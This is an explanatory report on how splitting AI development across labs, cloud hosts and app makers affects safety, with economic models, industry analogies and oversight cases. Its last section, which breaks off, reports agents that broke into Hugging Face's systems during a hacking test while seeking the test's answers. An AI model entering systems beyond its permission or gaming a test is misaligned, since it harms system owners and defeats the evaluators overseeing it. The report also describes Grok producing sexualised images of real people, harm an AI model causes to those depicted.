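Anthropic would have needed Amazon's help to withdraw Fable 5 from Bedrock, because AWS runs the accounts that hold Anthropic's models and Anthropic can't enter them. The technical part should have been easy for AWS, because its system already refuses requests for Fable 5 from customers who haven't accepted the storage rules and could refuse all requests in much the same way. Withdrawing a model from an outside host therefore depends mostly on whether the host agrees and how quickly it acts. A host that disagreed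 with the lab, or had promised its own customers uninterrupted service, might take longer.

A long chain of firms also makes it difficult to withdraw a model from only some users. AWS knows which company pays for an account but usually not which of its employees is using the model. If that company has built a product on Claude, AWS doesn't deal directly with the product's customers. To exclude only foreign nationals, Anthropic, AWS and each application company would have to check the people they deal with directly, and one careless company could let excluded users through. When a lab can't rely on those checks, it may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

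A few weeks after the order, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. If a government or Moonshot later decided the model was too dangerous, Moonshot could close its own service, but Nvidia's would keep running. The American government could order Nvidia to stop, but would then have to find every other host and everyone with a private copy, including people in countries that wouldn't cooperate.

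Kimi K3's size gives governments some influence over its use. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each the weights would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Few people own that many, so ordering the large hosts to stop serving the model would cut off most ordinary users. Such an order would do less to stop a well-funded criminal group or a foreign state, and smaller open-weight models run on much cheaper hardware.

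### More copies of the weights

Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't necessarily remove the weights from the host's computers, so a thief could still take them. AWS keeps a separate account for each lab in every region where Bedrock operates, and each account that holds a model is another place to protect. Every new host also adds engineers, administrators and contractors who might steal the weights or be tricked into helping a thief.

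Small risks add up across hosts. If the lab and three outside hosts each had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3.9%:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039

The real figures are unknown, and the risks won't be equal. A large cloud company may protect its machines better than a young lab can. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's hardware, so selling Claude through them probably adds less risk than bringing in a host that has never held the weights.

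Labs' security commitments have only partly covered outside companies that host their models. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out its safety commitments, required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet its security standard. But that standard didn't promise protection against "sophisticated insiders", a category that included people with lasting access to systems that process model weights. Some engineers at a cloud company would probably fall into that category. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

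Ordinary encryption protects a copy of the model only until the chips decrypt it to answer a request. A lab can also require the host to use confidential computing, but it would then need a way to verify this on machines it doesn't own and in accounts it can't access.

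## How splitting the stages changes spending on safety

When two firms share the revenue from an AI product, each pays the full cost of its own testing, security and misuse monitoring but gets only part of the resulting revenue, so each may do less of this work than a single owner would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this problem mathematically.

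### A lab, a specialist and one stream of revenue

In the model, a general-purpose lab moves first and brings its product to a safety level β₀. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the product for hospitals, then raises the level to β₁. Customers pay *r* for each unit of final safety. The lab receives a share δ of this revenue and the specialist gets the rest. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing about the product that matters, and the profits of the lab (G) and the specialist (D) are

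U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of the work done, so early improvements are cheap and later ones cost steadily more.

The specialist moves last, so its choice comes first in the calculation. Another unit of safety earns it (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁(β₁ − β₀). It stops when the two are equal, which means that it adds

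β₁ − β₀ = (1 − δ)r / 2c₁

This amount doesn't depend on what the lab did. The lab therefore knows that each unit it contributes will raise the final level by one unit, and it invests until δr equals 2c₀β₀:

β₀ = δr / 2c₀

The final safety level is the sum of the two contributions. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the firms bargain over δ before either invests. The example below fixes δ at ½.

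### Why a single owner would spend more

If *r* is 2 and both cost numbers are 1, each firm receives 1 for every unit of final safety. Each firm therefore contributes 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1.0. Each earns 1 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply that a single owner would invest more in safety, though they don't make this comparison themselves. A single owner would keep all the revenue, so a unit of safety would be worth 2 to it at either stage. It would contribute 1 at each stage and reach a level of 2.0, twice as high as the separate firms. Its profit would also be higher, at 2 compared with their combined 1.5. This argument for common ownership applies even if the separate firms know exactly what each is responsible for, because doing it could still be unprofitable for them.

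Changing the revenue split wouldn't raise the total in this example. If the lab took 90% of the revenue, it would contribute 0.9 and the specialist 0.1, which still adds up to 1.0.

The argument is much weaker for chips. A chip maker usually charges a price per chip and takes no share of the product's revenue, so paying it doesn't reduce what the other firms gain from an extra unit of safety. It also has little influence over how an AI model behaves. If c were 20 at the chip stage, a single owner would add only 0.05 units of safety there. Under the economic model, a lab therefore has some reason to own the application company, but hardly any to make its own chips.

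Separate firms can also agree to more than a fixed split of revenue, and Laufer and colleagues say in their June 2025 revision that more detailed contracts could leave both firms better off. A lab could, for instance, charge less to a specialist whose product passed an agreed set of tests. Some contracts already deal with safety directly. Anthropic's terms require Amazon to monitor Anthropic's newest models for misuse. The two firms in the example could earn another 0.5 between them by acting like a single owner, so they have good reason to try. But each would save money by doing less than it had promised, and the other might not notice.

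The model leaves out one advantage of a single owner. In it, the specialist can only add to the lab's safety work, but fine-tuning can also undo that work. A single owner that undid its own safeguards would bear the loss, while a separate specialist might not care as long as its customers didn't.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A regulator might try to fix the underspending by requiring a minimum level of safety, but such a rule can make the product less safe, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. Suppose the firms are already reaching a safety level of 1.0, and the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.8 but requires nothing of the lab. The lab can now contribute nothing, because the specialist will have to bring the product up to 0.8 by itself. Safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the lab's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and the specialist's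 profit falls to 0.16.

The table shows what other rules would do in the same example.

| Minimum safety level | Lab's contribution | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Specialist 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Lab 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Lab 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
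| Lab 1.0, specialist 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A stricter rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but the lab contributes only enough to stop the specialist from giving up. Rules for both firms raise safety and leave both with more profit. Without a rule, the firms couldn't rely on a verbal promise to do the same, because the specialist would gain by stopping early once the lab had done its part. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

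The last row matches what a single owner would choose without any rule. A regulator could therefore get the safety benefit of common ownership without a merger if it knew the right minimums and could measure safety, neither of which is easy. European law puts duties on firms at both stages, but most are to document, test and disclose, so they don't work quite like the minimums in the model.

Weak rules often backfire in the model, but the fall in safety isn't necessarily large. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind, some weak rule for the specialist will backfire, provided both firms receive some of the revenue. Their first numerical example sets a minimum of 0.49 in a market that would have reached 0.5 without it. In the example here, a rule for the specialist backfires only if the minimum is between 0.75 and 1.0, so safety falls by at most a quarter. If the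 lab received just 10% of the revenue, the range would shrink to between 0.95 and 1.0. A minimum at or above what firms already achieve can't backfire.

### Adding performance

In the fuller version of the model, both firms can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games by computer, varying the minimums and the division of revenue. The minimums again backfired when they were set slightly below the unregulated level of 0.5 and applied mainly to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues write that this happened under all three bargaining methods they tried, but in an appendix caption they write that backfiring wasn't visible under one of them.

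Combined profit was highest when the minimum safety level was 0.5 for the lab and 1.0 for the specialist. A single owner of both stages would choose the same levels.

The results change when safety and performance affect each other's costs. If it is expensive to improve both at once, the lab and the specialist divide the work. When a rule covers only one of them, that firm works on safety and the other on performance. If improving either safety or performance makes the other cheaper to improve, both firms may go beyond what the rules require.

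The June revision tested 105,651 pairs of minimums with revenue split equally. It also found that rules covering both firms can backfire if they fall mostly on the specialist, while rules covering only the lab never do.

### When buyers don't pay for safety

All of this depends on *r*, the amount customers pay for safety, which Laufer and colleagues don't estimate from real sales. *r* is probably substantial for faults that hurt the buyer. A retailer whose AI agent hands out unearned refunds loses its own money, so it should pay more for an agent that doesn't.

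Buyers have much less reason to pay for protecting other people. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack mostly benefits the potential victims, who aren't involved in the sale. Customers may even dislike such protection if it reduces their privacy, as Anthropic's monitoring rules on Amazon's cloud did at first.

Suppose each unit of safety is still worth 2 to society, but buyers pay for only a fifth of that, so *r* is 0.4. The separate firms would reach a safety level of 0.2 and the single owner 0.4, still twice as much. But the gap between them would shrink from 1.0 to 0.2, and both would be far below the socially best level of 2.0. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither arrangement would produce any. Common ownership helps firms act on existing rewards, but it gives them no new reason to prevent harm to outsiders. The model is therefore a weak argument for vertical integration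 when it comes to the most serious dangers, where nearly all the victims would be outsiders.

### One lab with many customers

A lab usually sells the same model to many companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a lab whose customers compete with one another, like travel agencies that all use AI chatbots. In the paper, safety work means collecting more training data. The lab's data helps every customer, though it may suit each one's needs less well than data the customer collects itself. Accidents cost the customers money and don't directly cost the lab anything, but the lab still gains from safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

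Competition makes the customers spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But it also lowers their profits, so stronger competition can reduce total safety work.

The lab may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of what its customers save. For example, an improvement might cost the lab $1 million and save each of ten customers $300,000, or $3 million in total. If the lab could recover only a quarter of those savings through higher fees, it would earn $750,000 and would not make the improvement. With 20 such customers, it would earn $1.5 million and go ahead. The ten customers would be willing to share the cost, but each negotiates its fee separately.

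If the lab bought one of the ten companies, it would keep that company's full $300,000 and earn $675,000 from the other nine. The total of $975,000 would fall just short of the cost of the improvement. Buying two would bring the total to $1.2 million, which is enough to pay for it. But the lab would then compete with its remaining customers, and might be less eager to sell them a safer model.

Tsoy finds that requiring a minimum level of safety from either the lab or its customers never reduces safety in this model, although a very strict rule could make customers stop using AI or drive the lab out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's simpler costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining.

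The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the lab already knows its share of the revenue when it decides how much to invest, so it can save money by leaving the work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the lab invests first and negotiates fees afterwards, when a customer who has to meet a legal minimum will pay more for a model that already comes close to it. Tsoy's sequence probably fits a lab that prices each new model on release, while Laufer and colleagues' fits a long partnership with a fixed division of revenue. The risk of backfiring may therefore depend on whether the contract sets the lab's share before it invests.

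Tsoy's results apply only to fairly ordinary mistakes, such as bad advice or offensive language, which become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks.

### Dividing liability between lab and deployer

If the law makes firms pay for the harm they cause outsiders, safety becomes more valuable to them even when buyers don't care about it. Lawmakers then have to decide which firm should pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, which favours placing liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any party that faces no liability will probably do too little. The book argues that existing rules often misplace liability for AI agents. For example, the person who approves an agent's final step may be liable when the designer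 of its faulty memory system isn't.

Laufer and colleagues' formulas can illustrate Shavell's point if δ stands for the lab's share of liability. Suppose safety work costs the lab a quarter as much as it costs the specialist, so that c₀ is 0.25 and c₁ is 1, and each unit of safety prevents damages of 2. Final safety is then 1 + 3δ:

| Lab's share of liability | Final safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
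| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.7 |

A single owner liable for everything would reach 5.0. Making the lab bear most of the liability gets closer to this, but each firm still ignores the damages the other would pay.

Tsoy, by contrast, concludes that if a regulator moves part of a fixed liability from the customers to the lab, the lab charges higher fees, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. This result assumes that the lab and each customer negotiate both the fee and the amount of safety work the customer will do, whereas in the example above each firm decides on its safety work alone.

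A large bank might well negotiate such terms with a lab, but a small retailer usually has to accept the lab's standard contract. A company that downloads published weights may have no contract to negotiate. The legal division of liability probably matters most for these smaller and more distant users, because they can't correct it through private bargaining.

In Tsoy's model, imposing new liability on the lab, rather than dividing existing liability, encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if additional training can prevent most of the accidents.

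*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends making developers and deployers jointly liable for systems that keep changing as users supply new data. This would give both a reason to cooperate on quick fixes and on defences against people who feed the system biased data. For open-source AI, liability would fall first on the company that adapts the system. That would encourage the company to adapt it carefully, but give the original lab less reason to test the model thoroughly before publishing it, even if testing were cheapest at that stage.

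A firm also can't pay more in damages than it owns, a limit that neither mathematical model includes. A small application company might therefore ignore any potential damages above that amount. A large integrated company could pay much more, but not enough to cover a catastrophe.

### American reactors under new owners

Nobody has measured how much a change of ownership affects spending on AI safety. Other dangerous industries have been through similar changes, including American nuclear power. After governments restructured electricity markets, public utilities sold about half of commercial US reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

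In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used a method called difference-in-differences to compare changes in several safety measures at reactors that were sold with changes at reactors that weren't. For instance, if incidents fell from ten to six a year at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the method would attribute a fall of two a year to the sale. This removes the effect of industry-wide improvements, but it can still mislead if the sold reactors were already improving faster.

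Hausman found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. In an article for a wider audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman (2014) says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The explanation is that managers in a competitive market have an incentive to avoid incidents, presumably because a reactor that has shut down produces no electricity to sell.

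This agrees with the idea that firms spend more on safety when they keep more of the reward, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of splitting stages among firms. The reactors changed owners at the same time as they lost regulated prices, so the study can't separate the two effects. Each reactor also still had one operator in charge of its safety, whereas an AI lab that sells through a cloud company to an application company shares safety work with both.

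A firm's incentive to spend on safety also depends on the kind of danger. Incidents that stop a reactor cost its owner money, much as an unreliable chatbot costs a retailer money. A major accident would mostly hurt outsiders, and American law limits how much nuclear operators have to pay for one. Such accidents are so rare that it is hard to judge their probability from a few years of good results. American reactors also had a specialised federal safety regulator before and after the sales, which AI labs don't have.

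### British railways after the break-up

British Rail, which ran the main-line railway as a single organisation, is a closer comparison because in April 1994 the government began splitting it into about 100 organisations and privatising them. Critics worried that this fragmentation would make the railway less safe.

Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, tested this with data on almost all fatal accidents from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents. Evans compared the privatised railway's safety record with what British Rail's earlier trends would have predicted. Comparing accident numbers before and after 1994 would have made almost any reorganisation look good, because British Rail had already been getting safer for years.

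The privatised railway had fewer accidents of every class than expected. Only deaths in train collisions and derailments were higher than expected, because of a severe crash at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. According to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007), he estimated that about 150 people were probably alive who would have died if the old trends had continued.

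That estimate depends on how fast safety would have improved anyway. A later paper listed by Imperial College London estimated that the rate of collisions, derailments and overruns was falling by 7.2% a year over the long term, enough to halve it roughly every nine years. Even a small error in the assumed trend adds up over a decade. The result also doesn't show that the break-up caused the improvement, since new equipment or better training might have.

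Evans also reviewed evidence from Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and the European Union. The few relevant studies gave no sign that restructuring had harmed rail safety.

The rail analyst Christian Wolmar still thinks privatisation contributed to a derailment at Hatfield in October 2000, BBC News reports. The Independent's *Who on earth would want to run the trains after this?* describes how this could have happened. Railtrack, which owned the track, had known for months that a rail was faulty, but its planned replacement was cancelled. Railtrack would have had to compensate the train operators for closing the line to replace the rail. A warning device also wasn't working before a crash at Southall, which the article blames on a botched reorganisation of a maintenance depot.

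These accounts are consistent with Evans, because a railway can have fewer accidents overall while its new contracts make a few particular accidents more likely. The cost of correcting such problems can come later. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, notes that privatisation brought significant early savings, but that the Hatfield derailment prompted a reappraisal of how much maintenance and renewal the railway needed.

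The railway evidence makes it hard to argue that dividing a dangerous system among many firms must make it less safe, but this evidence applies only partly to AI. Trains and tracks change more slowly than AI systems, and investigators can usually find the cause of a crash, such as a broken rail or a missed signal. Evans could also count nearly every fatal accident over 37 years, and no comparable record exists for AI. Ladbroke Grove shows that one severe accident can outweigh a general improvement in safety, and the worst AI accidents could be far larger.

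Railtrack's problem could easily arise in AI. If a cloud company had to compensate its customers whenever it withdrew a model, it would have a reason to keep a faulty model running.

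## Who oversees a company that owns every stage

Railtrack had to deal with other companies that ran trains on its track. But a company that designs its own chips, trains its own model and puts the model in its own apps has no outside chip supplier that could refuse to sell to it and no separate application company that could demand that it fix the model. Other people can still check its work, but most of them have either a good view of it or much power to stop it, not both.

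| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Anything it asks executives for | Any project, if necessary by replacing the chief executive | Directors may depend on a founder's votes |
| Internal safety committee | Test results and launch plans | Whatever the company's rules allow | Executives can usually overrule it or change the rules |
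| Outside auditors | What their contract opens to them | Nothing directly, though they can refuse to approve | The company normally chooses and pays them |
| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | Illegal conduct, through fines and court orders | Investigations take months, and laws have gaps |
| Staff | Their own part of the work, often before any outsider | Work that needs their help | They can lose their jobs |
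| App stores | The published app and complaints about it | New downloads and updates on phones | They don't control websites, and they earn money from apps |
| The press | Public behaviour and leaked documents | Nothing directly | It usually arrives after the harm |

The board has the most formal power. But founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, so a director who blocked a founder's plans could lose their seat.

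### DeepMind's bid for independence

The AI lab DeepMind tried to limit its future owner's power before it was sold. Google bought the London company in 2014 for an estimated $650 million. According to the Oxford Martin School, early investor Jaan Tallinn said that Google's offer to create an ethics board was a strong reason DeepMind chose it over other bidders, but added that he hadn't been privy to the details of the negotiations.

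In the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, relaying an article in the magazine 1843, says the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) that DeepMind might create. Outsiders didn't know who sat on the board, though DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be members. They therefore couldn't tell whether the board was independent of the lab or whether it ever did anything.

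DeepMind's managers then spent years asking for a separate legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The Wall Street Journal first reported this a few weeks later, and its report is excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work from then on.

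DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale, when it could still choose another buyer. Afterwards it relied on Google for money and computing, and Google could stop negotiating. Agreements between a parent and its subsidiary are hard to enforce because the parent has a large say in whether the subsidiary goes to court. DeepMind's case suggests that a lab that wants independent oversight should settle the terms before it sells itself, and give someone outside the corporate group the right to enforce them. It doesn't show that DeepMind's research became less safe after 2021.

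Google reorganised DeepMind again in 2026, and needed no outsider's consent to do so. In August, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab, gave up its daily management to become Alphabet's chief scientist. He remains its chair, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs it, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Google also decided to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which brings the team closer to the company's lobbyists. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports internal concerns that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. But people who no longer report to DeepMind might instead find it easier to criticise its launches.

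### Google's safety documents

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, outsiders could see that a safety document was missing, but they could not make Google hold the release until it was ready. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March and published its model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, on 16 April. It explained the delay by calling the first release experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

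Google has since become more punctual, and published Gemini 3 Pro's model card at launch in November 2025. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is trivial for Google, but a public finding that it broke the law might matter to the company.

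The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, notes that Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. But it remained unclear which body inside the company could halt a launch independently of the executives. The institute recommends an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It similarly criticizes OpenAI, whose leaders can override their Safety Advisory Group, so weak internal committees are not limited to integrated companies.

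### Grok's images on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. xAI owned both the model and the platform, so one corporate group made the images and spread them.

Outsiders could see the problem without special access. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from the last week of December. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that over half of the images the group studied showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The ages are rough because the group used Google's Gemini to judge them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a later figure from the Center for Countering Digital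 Hate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation by 12 January. A spokesman for the European Commission called the images illegal and disgusting, as UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reports. The Commission also ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

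The company could have stopped the images fastest, but it did less. Musk replied to some of them with laughing emojis. On 9 January, X began telling people who publicly asked Grok to edit a picture that only paying subscribers could do so. CNA's *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* reports that users could still make sexualised images in X's Grok tab and post them, and that the standalone Grok app still generated images without a subscription.

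The investigations have been much slower than the first letters. On 14 October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would determine whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must issue a provisional view and let X reply before making a final decision. The European Commission had not announced an outcome by 3 December either.

Ofcom did secure some changes without a ruling. It couldn't investigate images made in the standalone Grok service, because the Act only partly covers chatbots. But after talking to Ofcom, xAI blocked that service from producing images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis, and later kept British users from making pornography with it. The restrictions evidently didn't work everywhere, since Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not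 consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw their services, or to make internet providers block the site. So the regulator's strongest power would work through outside suppliers, and even a company that owns its chips, data centres and apps needs other firms to carry its traffic and process its payments.

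### The risk that X left out

The EU's Digital Services Act had already required X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks its services create, including risks of this kind. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X has published mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on X as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it.

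Internal documents suggest that Grok's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

Common ownership may have made the omission easier, since the same group decided what counted as part of the platform and what counted as part of the chatbot. If X had bought Grok from another company, it would have needed a contract, and its lawyers would probably have asked who was liable for illegal images. X could then have switched Grok off and blamed the supplier, and the threat of a large fine would have given it a reason to do so. But X might still have kept a feature that brought in users. Musk's attitude probably mattered at least as much as common ownership, and the scandal alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

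### What Apple and Google did

On 9 January, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with the violations. Under Google's rules, apps that don't prohibit the exploitation of children face "immediate removal". The senators also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed apps such as ICEBlock, which tracked immigration officers, when the Department of Homeland Security asked, according to PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*.

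Apple did pressure xAI, but privately. It told the senators in a letter that it had contacted the teams behind X and Grok and reviewed their next updates. It decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, so it rejected Grok's update and warned that it might remove the app, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* (2026). Apple approved Grok's second submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

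The public learned of this in April, when NBC News obtained the letter. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that Google had not published a reply to the senators, so it isn't clear what Google did, if anything. Google's own Gemini competes with Grok, so removing Grok could have looked like an attack on a rival, and the owner of X might well have sued.

Apple got a response from xAI long before any regulator reached a decision, so an app store is a real check on an integrated company. But users couldn't know what standard Apple had applied or whether Grok met it. Removing Grok from the App Store would also have left it available on the web.

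Apple is willing to remove popular AI apps. In November 2026 it pulled Talkie, a Chinese-developed chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, from its store worldwide after reports that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Apple's and Google's stores still carried Musk's Grok on 3 December, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), but the Talkie and Grok cases differ in too many ways to prove that Apple went easy on Musk. Sherman, who campaigns against apps that make fake nudes, cites an estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from them. The estimate seems to include Grok, which does many other things, so it probably overstates what the stores earn from fake nudes, but they do have money at stake.

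### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed public comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Its summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

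| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

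The two less integrated companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, average 2.47, while Google, Meta and xAI average 1.33. This gap is weak evidence against integration because scores differ even more among the integrated companies. Google is 1.36 points ahead of xAI and only 0.27 behind OpenAI. Even if ownership had no effect and the five companies were ranked at random, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places one time in ten.

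The pattern nearly disappears when the other four companies are included. Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. Alibaba designs chips, runs a large cloud and trains its own models, so it belongs with the integrated companies. The other three own fewer stages. Under this rough division, the integrated companies average 1.21 and the rest average 1.32.

Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of integration from the effects of their other differences. Google and Meta are older companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI began as research labs with safety in their founding aims, and both sell models to businesses, which may ask for more documentation than users of a free app. xAI is young, like Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is integrated and run by Musk. Any of these differences could explain the scores. A better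 test would follow many companies before and after they bought a supplier, but no such data exist.

The changes over time point to causes other than ownership. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) gave xAI a score of 1.23 and Meta 1.06. A year later, xAI's score had fallen by almost half and Meta's had risen by a quarter, although both companies were integrated throughout. Some of xAI's fall may reflect the Grok scandal, because the new edition added an indicator for major safety incidents. For the first time, xAI also didn't answer the survey. The two editions used somewhat different indicators, so small changes in score mean little.

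The companies control most of the evidence. The institute says it can't verify their claims, and that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. It couldn't judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish details of that protection. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

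A second ranking would help check the index, but the closest alternative overlaps with it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that ranks companies' published safety frameworks, updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's panel does its own scoring for the frameworks grade, but it uses SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence, so agreement between the two rankings would be weak confirmation.

Whether or not they own every stage, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which suggests that competition affects these promises more than ownership does.

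### The integrated companies' defence

Integrated companies mostly defend integration by citing cost and supply, though they also promote its speed, as Braithwaite notes. SpaceX told investors that it had created the most ambitious vertically integrated innovation engine on or off the planet. A defender of integration could argue from claims like these that it helps safety, because a company that controls the whole system can build in security and fix faults quickly, and because profits from other businesses reduce the pressure to release a model early.

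The index offers some support for the first. It credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarking, which marks AI-generated output so that people can identify it later. A company that owns both the model and popular apps can add the mark in the model and check for it in the apps. The index also counts it as progress that Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for the whole group, but it gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment. xAI had enough control to shut off Grok's image editing everywhere on the first day, but it began by limiting one way of accessing it to paying customers.

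The second argument fits Google best. In the summer of 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended delays to its frontier models after a quarter in which its cloud business had posted record results. A lab whose only income came from selling models would have found those delays harder to afford. This doesn't show that Google delayed them for safety, and Google still faces pressure despite its other profits. When Alphabet announced its new AI leadership in August, its shares fell 4%, partly because investors worried that Google was falling behind.

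## Who noticed and who could act in the incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents from four leading labs entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Each incident involved the lab, the owner of the system the agent entered, and sometimes an outside tester. The incidents give some idea of who notices such a failure first and whether they can do anything about it.

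### Hugging Face finds an intruder

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can break into computers. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for the test's answers, agents taking it broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that Nvidia has since agreed to buy.

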